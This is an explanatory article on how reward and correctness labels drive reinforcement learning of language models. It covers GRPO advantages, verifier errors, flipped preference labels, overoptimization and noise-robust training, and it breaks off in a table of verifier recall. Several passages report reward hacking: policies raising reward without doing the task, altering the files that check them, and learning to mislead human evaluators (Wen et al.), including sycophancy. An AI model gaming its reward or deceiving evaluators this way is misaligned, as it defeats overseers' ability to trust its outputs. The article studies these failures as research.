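# Reward and correctness labels in reinforcement learning of language models: the effect of wrong labels, and tasks without a correct answer

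## How a label becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output and receives a number that rates it. Training then adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast quantity of text, and then usually learns from worked examples to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers apply reinforcement learning after that, both to shape how the model converses and to improve its mathematics and programming.

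Most of the scores are based on a label, a recorded judgment that training treats as true, such as the stored answer to a mathematics problem or a person's choice between two replies. Some labels are wrong. Even when a label is right, the procedure that turns it into a score may produce a wrong score, and for some tasks, such as writing a poem, it is unclear what a right label would be. How these problems affect the model depends on how the label is used in training.

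### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, an older term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. In each training step, the policy samples several responses, called rollouts, to the same prompt. Sampling is random, so on a mathematics problem some rollouts may reach the right answer while others do not. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, the reward. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the well-scored responses a little more probable and the badly scored ones a little less. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, or 512 scored responses per step.

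The policy learns only from responses that it samples. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the process as moving probability among responses that the starting model could already produce. With an all-or-nothing reward, an answer that never appears in a rollout earns no reward and has no effect on training. Likewise, a scoring flaw that would accept a nonsensical answer does no harm until the policy gives that answer.

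The reward is also usually a single score for the whole response. A long solution that contains a faulty step but ends on the right number receives full credit, and the update makes all of its tokens more likely, including those in the faulty step. Some systems score the intermediate steps separately.

### Scores from human comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the label is a person's preference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described what became the standard recipe. Contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one.

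The researchers used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training raises the number for the preferred response relative to that for the rejected one. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two numbers is the logarithm of the odds that a person would choose the first response over the second, so a gap of zero means even odds. Finally, the researchers trained the policy on about 31,000 further prompts, with only the reward model scoring its responses. A contractor's mistake could therefore affect the policy only through what the reward model had generalized from the comparisons.

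Preference labels can also come from a language model. For one of its reward models, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier language model judge each pair of responses four times, randomizing the order of the two, and kept only the pairs with a clear average verdict. Whether a person or a model supplies the label, it is relative. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen response is often not correct in any general sense, only better than the alternatives shown with it. A label can therefore correctly identify the better response even when both are wrong.

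A reward model is an approximation, and a policy that chases its scores hard enough will find responses that it overrates. The standard precaution is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. If a response has become ten times as probable under the policy as it was under the starting model, its contribution to the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3β. A larger β holds the policy closer to where it began. The penalty carries no information about which responses are good, however. It restrains a change in the right direction just as it restrains one that exploits a bad score.

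### Scores from automatic checks

On some tasks, a program or model called a verifier can check whether a response is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with this check. In that recipe, a correct response earned a reward of 10 and any other response 0. For school mathematics problems, the verifier extracted the last number in the response and compared it with the reference answer, the stored solution that serves as the label. For instructions with a testable constraint, a small function tested whether the response obeyed it.

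DeepSeek-AI asked its model to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find it. It checked the model's programs by running them against prepared test cases. It avoided reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had observed that they led to reward hacking at scale, in which the policy raises its training reward without doing the intended task better. For general requests, where no such rule applied, it used reward models. A single policy can therefore receive both kinds of score during training.

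*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, distinguishes three kinds of verifier: programs that compare answers, systems that execute the response (for example, by running code against tests), and language models that read the response and compare it with the reference. A language model used this way is called a judge.

### Group comparison: GRPO

A raw score of 1 means little by itself. On an easy problem nearly every rollout earns it, while on a hard one it marks a rare success. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with what the policy could have expected on that prompt. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to supply this expectation, typically one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the expectation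 from the other rollouts for the same prompt. If the rewards in a group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then rollout i, with reward rᵢ, has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

A rollout's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below its group's average. In the simplest form of the update, given in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), each rollout moves the parameters in the direction that would make it more probable, multiplied by its advantage. A positive advantage raises the rollout's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero leaves it alone. The full algorithm also limits how far a single batch can shift any probability, and it keeps the KL penalty as a separate term. This penalty can be weak. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient, β, to 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with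 a copy of the current policy every 400 steps.

A group of eight rollouts for one mathematics problem might contain two correct ones. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to each rollout it accepts and 0 to each it rejects. If it makes no mistakes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout then gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one wrong rollout, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484, so the three accepted rollouts each get +1.29 and the other five each get −0.77. The table also shows the opposite mistake, in which the verifier rejects one of the two correct rollouts.

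| Verifier's decisions | Correct, rewarded | Correct, refused | Wrong, rewarded | Wrong, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | +1.73 | – | – | −0.58 |
| One wrong rollout accepted | +1.29 | – | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One correct rollout refused | +2.65 | −0.38 | – | −0.38 |

(These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does in its statement of GRPO. Software that divides by one less gives +1.62 and −0.54 in the first row.)

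In the second row, the update treats the accepted wrong rollout exactly like the two correct ones. Its advantage is +1.29 when it should have been −0.58, so the update raises its probability instead of lowering it. The correct rollouts lose a quarter of their advantage, and a third of the group's total positive advantage goes to a wrong response. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. The lasting damage depends on why the verifier accepted the response. If it did so by chance, updates from later groups will mostly push the other way. But if the response had a feature that the verifier reliably mistakes for correctness, other rollouts with that feature will also be rewarded, and the policy will learn it.

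If the verifier wrongly rejects one of the two correct rollouts, that rollout gets an advantage of −0.38, which mildly lowers its probability, and the other correct rollout is reinforced more strongly than if both had been accepted. If the verifier rejects both, all eight rewards and advantages are zero, so the prompt affects that update only through the KL penalty.

The worst case in a group of eight is a problem that the policy cannot yet solve. If one wrong rollout is marked correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest that the formula can produce at this group size. The advantage is this large because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which, as Lambert notes, inflates advantages on prompts where nearly all the rollouts share one outcome. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, so a lone accepted rollout would get +0.875, and each of two accepted rollouts would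 get +0.75. The drawback is a weaker signal from hard problems on which one rollout has found the right answer.

### False positives, false negatives and the true reward

A false positive is a wrong response that receives reward, and a false negative is a correct response that the verifier refuses. Rad and colleagues define the two error rates as conditional probabilities: the false-positive rate is the chance of reward given that a response is wrong, and the false-negative rate is the chance of no reward given that it is correct. (One minus both rates is Youden's index, J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for an uninformative one.)

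Neither rate gives the share of rewards that go to wrong rollouts. In the example, the verifier accepted one in six of the wrong rollouts, a false-positive rate of about 17 percent, yet a third of the rewarded rollouts were wrong. The gap widens as problems get harder. If only 5 percent of rollouts are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct rollout and a tenth of the wrong ones, about two thirds of the rewards go to wrong rollouts.

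These definitions assume some standard of correctness. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the reward that the policy receives with the true reward, which a hypothetical perfect verifier would give. In practice, researchers substitute a trusted checker for the perfect verifier and use its scores to monitor training rather than to train the policy. A training reward that climbs while the true reward stalls or falls is the typical sign of reward hacking. Even the true reward depends on what the designer decides to count as correct. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a right final answer, then a right answer reached by flawed steps is a false positive.

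Egashira and colleagues also distinguish random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if, given whether the response is actually correct, it does not depend on the prompt or the response. For example, a verifier that flipped a random tenth of its verdicts would have the same error rates however the policy changed. A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the response. A verifier might reject correct answers in a certain notation, or accept any answer close to the right number. The rates of systematic errors can change during training, because the policy may learn to avoid that notation or to give answers that are only close. An error rate measured before training may therefore not hold later.

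### Four situations behind a doubtful score

The label may be wrong. If the answer key lists 54 for "7 × 8", a verifier that works correctly will still mark every response of 56 as wrong and reward every response of 54. This one error produces both false negatives and false positives each time the prompt is used. In RLHF, a label can be wrong because a rater misreads a response or clicks on the wrong one.

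In other cases the label is right but the verifier is wrong, so rechecking the answer key would not fix the error. For example, a program that compares strings will mark "0.5" wrong if the key has "1/2". A program may also fail to find the final answer in the response, or a test suite may omit the one input on which the submitted code fails. In some environments, the policy can alter the files used to check its output.

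Raters may also disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the contractors who labelled OpenAI's comparisons agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. That figure alone is not enough to tell how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from real differences in what people wanted from a response. The recorded choice looks the same either way, and training treats it as correct.

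Finally, a task may have no criterion of correctness. Lambert contrasts asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States. Lacking a criterion is different from disagreement, since people can disagree about whether a proof is valid, which has an answer, and they can all prefer the same poem without making the other one incorrect. The terms false positive and false negative don't apply to the poems, because nothing settles which responses are wrong. Training can still proceed, with a reward model or judge returning a number, GRPO standardizing it within the group, and the policy changing in response. The choice of what to score can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi distinguish such badly specified criteria from mistaken verdicts, because a more accurate judge corrects only the verdicts.

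## Wrong preference labels in human feedback

When a rater picks the worse of two replies, the mistake affects the policy only through the reward model. Correct labels on similar pairs may outweigh the error, or training may amplify it by pushing the policy toward whatever replies the reward model scores highly. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the wrong labels have something in common.

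### What a flipped label does to the scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if responses A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training minimizes −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. Each label shifts the difference between the two responses' scores toward the recorded choice, with a gradient of size 1 − P. If the reward model gives response A a 90 percent chance of beating response B, a label for A has a gradient of size 0.1, and a label for B has one of size 0.9 in the opposite direction. The gradients cancel when labels for A outnumber labels for B nine to one. The reward model therefore learns how often each response was chosen in the labels, including the wrong labels.

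Suppose that mistakes reverse a share e of all choices at random. A label then favors A either because the rater preferred A and recorded it correctly, or because the rater preferred B and a mistake reversed the choice:

observed preference for A = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

The observed preference differs from one half by (1 − 2e)(P − ½). When e is below one half, the response that people prefer still wins more often, but by a smaller margin. At one half, the labels carry no information, and above it, the less preferred response wins more often. The table shows a pair in which 90 percent of people prefer A. The last column instead applies to pairs on which people are almost evenly split. It gives 1/(1 − 2e)², which is approximately how many times as many labels are needed to establish which response people prefer as would be needed without errors.

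| Flip rate e | Observed preference for A | Score gap | Labels needed on a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |

Large gaps shrink more than small ones. With 20 percent of labels flipped, even a unanimous preference appears as 80 percent, so no gap can exceed log 4, or 1.39. The flips also make the gaps inconsistent with one another. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, then A leads C by 4.39. After the flips, the first two gaps are each 1.05, but the gap between A and C is 1.34 instead of 2.09. No set of three scores reproduces all three frequencies, so the reward model can only approximate them.

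A minority choice isn't necessarily a mistake. When P is 0.9, one person in ten prefers B, and the Bradley–Terry model accounts for this as ordinary variation. Flipped labels are errors in addition to that variation.

### Experiments with flipped labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs in four public datasets, then trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered labels. They concluded that performance held until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were wrong. At 30 percent, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy, but this is a larger loss than it appears, because random guessing is right half the time. A model that falls from 70 to 63 percent accuracy keeps nine tenths of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

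The damage from wrong labels also depends on the dataset. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Accuracy fell from 83.9 percent with the original labels to 69.4 percent with a fifth of them flipped and 60.6 percent with two fifths flipped. The same model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, started at 66.5 percent and fell only to 64.4 percent. One explanation is that HH-RLHF is already so noisy that flipping more labels removes less information.

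*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wrong labels on HelpSteer2, where raters record how much better one response is on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict these levels, after replacing some of the labels with uniformly random ones. The model's RewardBench average was 0.843 with clean labels, 0.804 with a quarter of them random, 0.757 with half, 0.722 with three quarters and 0.532 with all of them, where guessing would give 0.5. A random label often favors the correct response by luck, because three of the seven levels lie on the correct side, three lie on the wrong side and one is a tie. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses only about 21 percent of the preferences, and at that rate the formula predicts that the order should stay the same.

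Afsharrad and colleagues also moved every label up or down by one level, and the average stayed at 0.846. A shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. Scores for single categories varied erratically. The reasoning score fell to 0.619 when half the labels were arbitrary but rose to 0.724 when three quarters were, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

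Accuracy can hold up while confidence falls because accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. Random flips shrink the gap between the scores without changing its sign. Shen and colleagues found that as they flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the better response would win moved toward 0.5. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from a language model, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30 percent flipped. The reward model trained on the original labels had been overconfident, and the flips reduced that overconfidence.

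Because datasets are finite, enough wrong labels also reduce the reward model's accuracy. With 40 percent of labels flipped, a close pair needs about 25 times as many labels as it would without errors. Preference datasets rarely contain many labels for the same pair, so the reward model has to average over similar pairs. Accuracy is likely to fall first on unusual prompts, which have few similar pairs.

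### How many labels are wrong

People make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, which a uniform flip rate, though convenient for experiments, doesn't capture. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, describe the error rate as a function of the example and expect it to be higher for complex or ambiguous prompts. If most errors fall on pairs of nearly equal quality, they do little harm, since either order is almost right. Errors do more harm when the difference matters but is hard to judge, as with a subtle bug in a program. If raters get 60 percent of such pairs wrong, the reward model learns the wrong order for them. If these pairs made up a tenth of the dataset and the error rate elsewhere were 5 percent, the average error rate would still be only 10.5 percent.

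Pan and colleagues estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets. The estimates were 48 percent for Stanford Human Preferences, which draws on Reddit, 39 percent for HH-RLHF, 6.1 percent for UltraFeedback, 3.6 percent for HelpSteer and 1.4 percent for the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags examples whose recorded label conflicts with a trained classifier's prediction. The paper also presents a separate method that uses optimal transport to train a reward model despite wrong labels.

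Cleanlab's high estimates of label errors in HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences are hard to interpret because Cleanlab examined each response separately. In these two datasets, a label records only whether a response won or lost against one alternative, so a good response that lost to a better one will look mislabelled even though the rater chose correctly. The three datasets with low estimates contain ratings of individual responses, so the difference may be due as much to the form of the labels as to the care of the raters.

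Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each pair of responses, they averaged how much higher the models scored the preferred response than the rejected one. This average gap was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had trained on the opposite label. The researchers then used GPT-4 to judge a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded choice on 16 percent of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps, 54 percent of those with gaps near zero, and 96 percent of the 500 with the largest positive gaps.

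By GPT-4's standard, most labels in the bottom group were reversed, while the middle group contained pairs of replies that were about equally good. In one of these pairs, a user wanted help with a running routine, and both replies asked what kind. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping those labels made the data useful. Models trained on the next fifth did about as well as chance. A single noise figure that combines reversed labels with near ties does not show this difference.

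None of these methods can distinguish an error from a sincere disagreement. The 73 percent agreement among OpenAI's raters is consistent with either. If all raters shared the same preference and each made independent mistakes at rate e, two raters would agree in (1 − e)² + e² of cases, which puts e at about 16 percent. But agreement would be the same with no mistakes if 84 percent of people preferred one response in each pair and 16 percent preferred the other. GPT-4's verdict can't show which explanation is right, since it is one more opinion. Asking the same rater to judge the same pair again would help, because a careless choice is less likely to be repeated than a considered one. More careful labelling would not remove disagreements between raters with different values.

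### Errors that raters share

Mistakes that raters share change what a reward model's scores measure, whereas random mistakes make the scores less precise. Suppose raters respond to quality but also favor longer replies. If reply A is better than reply B by 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale, but B's extra length is worth 1.5 points to the raters, they will choose A only 38 percent of the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices will give B the higher score. More labels from these raters will make the scores more precise without removing the bias. A test on held-out labels from the same raters won't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same bias.

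If raters favor replies that agree with them, the reward model gives higher scores to agreement, whether or not the user is right. This tendency drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) argue that noisy labels and superficial features make each other worse. Neural networks readily use features such as length, phrasing and style as shortcuts. Noise would encourage this because length is visible in every pair, so a reward model can learn its effect on raters' choices from the whole dataset even if many labels are flipped. A particular factual mistake, by contrast, appears in only a few pairs. The researchers' method represents each response by a small number of active, non-negative features, which discourages the reward model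 from combining many weak cues. They report less overoptimization and better results on unfamiliar data than with standard reward models.

Raters may also be unable to tell that an answer is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on an imperfect human-derived reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Majority voting offers little protection, because a second rater with the same limited time and knowledge would probably make the same mistake. For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone, given only for right answers to questions and for programs that passed every unit test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The question-answering reward did not encourage better explanations, and evaluators who found the explanations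 unconvincing often marked themselves unsure. Training on either approval or correctness can therefore neglect the other.

### How training selects overrated responses

Even a reward model that is right on average will overrate the responses that score highest. Its score for a response is the true quality plus some error, so a response can reach the top through high quality, a favorable error or both. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 100 responses will then score about 3.5 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 points above average. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, so it also selects for favorable errors.

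In this simple case, quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses that raters compared. For example, longer replies may really have been better among those the raters saw, and the reward model may extend that trend to replies ten times as long.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall by replacing human raters with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model. It supplied the labels for training smaller reward models and also served as the true reward. As optimization against a smaller model continued, the true reward first rose and then declined. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

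gain in true reward = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and data. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). According to the formula, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

Larger policies scored better overall and gained less from the training, but they overoptimized about as much as smaller ones and peaked at a similar KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the true reward.

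Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Each response's implied score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training, and these scores go into the Bradley–Terry loss. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve described DPO and similar methods when they used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. Smaller models relied more on response length. Correcting the loss for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

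More labels postpone the decline, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that under simplified assumptions the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true reward among responses, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the others, while the best of n normally distributed values is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the labels provide no information to guide further optimization.

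The researchers tested the predicted dependence on M, the number of comparisons, by training small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The small models then chose from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99 percent of the variation in the best true reward, while M itself explained 57 percent. Log M fitted almost as well as √(log M). If the best true reward is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 percent.

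The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6 percent of them. These errors are mild because they fall mainly on near ties. The result also concerns the shape of the curve, which can persist even if noise lowers the reward at every point. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

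### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Flipped labels can affect the speed of training as well as its direction. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), up to a common factor. At β = 1, a score gap of 2.20 raises the odds of A over B ninefold, while the gap of 1.05 that remains after 20 percent of labels are flipped raises them less than threefold. Random flips therefore act much like a stronger penalty. A developer can compensate for uniform shrinkage by lowering β, and GRPO cancels it in the advantages by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Neither method restores distinctions that the reward model failed to learn.

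In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how the separation between a reward model's scores affects training. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores the model gives to the current policy's responses to a prompt. If the variance is low, likely responses all receive similar scores and the policy has little to learn from. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles this minimum. The bound does not depend on accuracy, because a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still give them nearly equal scores.

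The main experiment used one public reward model as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several others. One of these compressed the true reward's scores into a narrower range but kept their order, so its accuracy was perfect. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked the policy's own responses correctly only about two thirds of the time. During the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the correlation with improvement in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 for an average of the two. The correlation for accuracy was negative partly because the experiment deliberately included the perfectly accurate model with compressed scores.

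The advantage faded with longer training, as the true reward leveled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less divergence from the starting model. Measured accuracy depended on which responses the researchers used. A reward model trained only on responses from the public dataset ranked 76 percent of that dataset's pairs correctly but only 59 percent of pairs from the policy. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

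They also compared four public reward models on several policies, and none was best for all of them. The model that was least accurate on RewardBench had the highest variance in its scores. Training with it raised its own score the most, but the true reward did not rise as much. A benchmark score alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing a reward model. The policy changes faster when the reward model's scores are further apart, but the change helps only if those scores are accurate on the responses the policy produces.

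### Training on labels known to be noisy

Developers who expect wrong labels can change the loss or change the data. Label smoothing, the simplest change to the loss, treats every label as only partly reliable:

smoothed loss = −(1 − α) log P − α log(1 − P)

with α a small number such as 0.1. The loss on a single pair is lowest at P = 1 − α, so no label can drive two scores arbitrarily far apart. The formula is also exactly the average loss that would result from flipping a share α of the labels at random. Smoothing therefore cannot restore the gaps that wrong labels have compressed, and on average it compresses them further. Its benefit is that it discourages memorization and overconfidence. Wang and colleagues tested it on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the strongest preferences. With ordinary labels, the training loss quickly fell to zero as the reward model learned surface patterns. Smoothed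 labels kept the loss above zero and led to significantly better results.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, tried instead to recover the loss that correct labels would have given. Let L be the DPO loss on a pair as recorded and L′ the loss with the two responses swapped. The corrected loss, as restated by Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, is

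corrected loss = [(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

The recorded order is right with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e. Averaged over both cases, the loss for the true order has the coefficient (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e, and the terms for the reversed order cancel. Dividing by 1 − 2e then leaves the loss for the true order. The argument holds only if the flip rate e is known, below one half and the same for every pair. In tests on generating positive film reviews and on HH-RLHF, the corrected version of DPO was more robust to noise than ordinary DPO and the other remedies that Chowdhury and colleagues tried.

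The correction is right on average but can be unstable on a finite dataset. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the weights on L and L′ are 1.33 and −0.33. At 40 percent they are 3 and −2, so chance imbalances in the data have a much larger effect. The loss also has no lower limit. Widening the gap in the recorded direction always reduces it, even on a mislabelled pair. The method relies on opposing updates from similar pairs to cancel, which they will not do if the network is flexible enough to memorize each pair separately.

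Zhang and colleagues adapted smoothing and the corrected loss to reward models and compared them with their own filtering method. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over tests on the training datasets and on RewardBench.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 72.6 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Label smoothing | 72.6 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
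| Correction for flip rate | 74.1 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| Filtering by two models | 76.9 | 74.2 | 68.2 |

With 20 percent of the preference labels flipped, both changes to the loss gained about two points. With 40 percent flipped, neither beat the standard loss, even though the added flips were random, as the correction assumes.

Filtering removes pairs whose labels are suspected to be wrong, usually because they have a high loss, meaning that the reward model strongly favors the response that the rater rejected. But a reward model that has already learned from some wrong labels will keep pairs that agree with those errors and discard pairs that would correct them. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained two reward models side by side, each selecting low-loss pairs for the other, and ordered the data from easy to hard so that the two would learn at a similar pace. With 40 percent of the HH-RLHF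 labels flipped, this method scored 74.4 percent on RewardBench, compared with 67.6 percent for a single model that filtered its own data. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, it scored 61.1 percent, only slightly above the 60.0 percent for the standard loss.

Filtering only partly separates wrong labels from correct labels that are hard to fit. Among the 40 percent of pairs with the highest loss, 83 percent had flipped labels, so about one pair in six was correctly labelled. Removing doubtful pairs can also help when no noise has been added. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on all of HH-RLHF and another on half as many pairs, chosen for their consistently low loss. They then trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with reference responses. On helpfulness, the policy from the smaller set won 41 percent of comparisons and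 lost 22 percent, while the policy from the full set won 32 percent and lost 25 percent.

The optimal-transport method of Pan and colleagues finds likely wrong labels by checking whether similar responses have consistent labels. It represents each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions. Each match carries a penalty that rises with the distance between the texts and the difference between label and prediction, so a label that disagrees with those of similar responses gets a high penalty. The method leaves the labels with the highest penalties unmatched, ideally a share equal to the estimated noise rate, and trains on the rest. It assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores and that wrong labels break this pattern. If raters consistently overvalue length, their labels agree with one another,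 and the method does not detect the error.

With a fifth of the labels flipped, the method raised the share of variation in clean test labels that the reward model explained from 64 to 77 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 9 to 31 percent on HelpSteer. The effect on a policy was smaller. Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 20 steps and used another language model to judge its safety. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the safety score rose from 0.727 with the standard reward model to 0.745 with the filtered one. On a second test made up of toxic requests, it rose from 0.217 to 0.268.

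## The errors automatic checkers make

A verifier's errors directly affect the rewards of individual rollouts, with no reward model to average them out. These errors can occur when the verifier extracts the final answer, compares it with the reference answer, runs tests, checks a formal proof or relies on a judge.

### Finding the answer

Extraction errors mostly produce false negatives, since a garbled answer rarely matches the reference. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a manual check of several public verifiers. One lost the exponent when it read a² from the box that marks the final answer, and another occasionally stalled. Parsing could alter the reference answer too, so the developers put the reference in its own box before parsing it. A lost exponent can also cause a false positive, because a verifier that reads both a² and a³ as a will treat them as equal.

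Verifiers also expect different formats. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested three verifier configurations on correct answers. They accepted between 0 and 75 percent of the answers when these were in a box, and between 28 and 49 percent when the words "The answer is" came first. Xin doesn't count these rejections as defects, because some verifiers rely on other software to extract the answer, but a developer who forgets to add it will still reject correct responses. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

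### Comparing the answer with the reference

A rule-based verifier uses hand-written rules to decide which expressions count as equal. These rules seldom accept a wrong answer but reject many right ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used verifiers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They judged the verifiers against GPT-4o, whose verdicts had agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples. Precision, the share of accepted responses that were correct, was at least 98 percent in every test. The table gives each verifier's recall, the percentage of correct responses it accepted. The false-negative rate is 100 percent minus recall.

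| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

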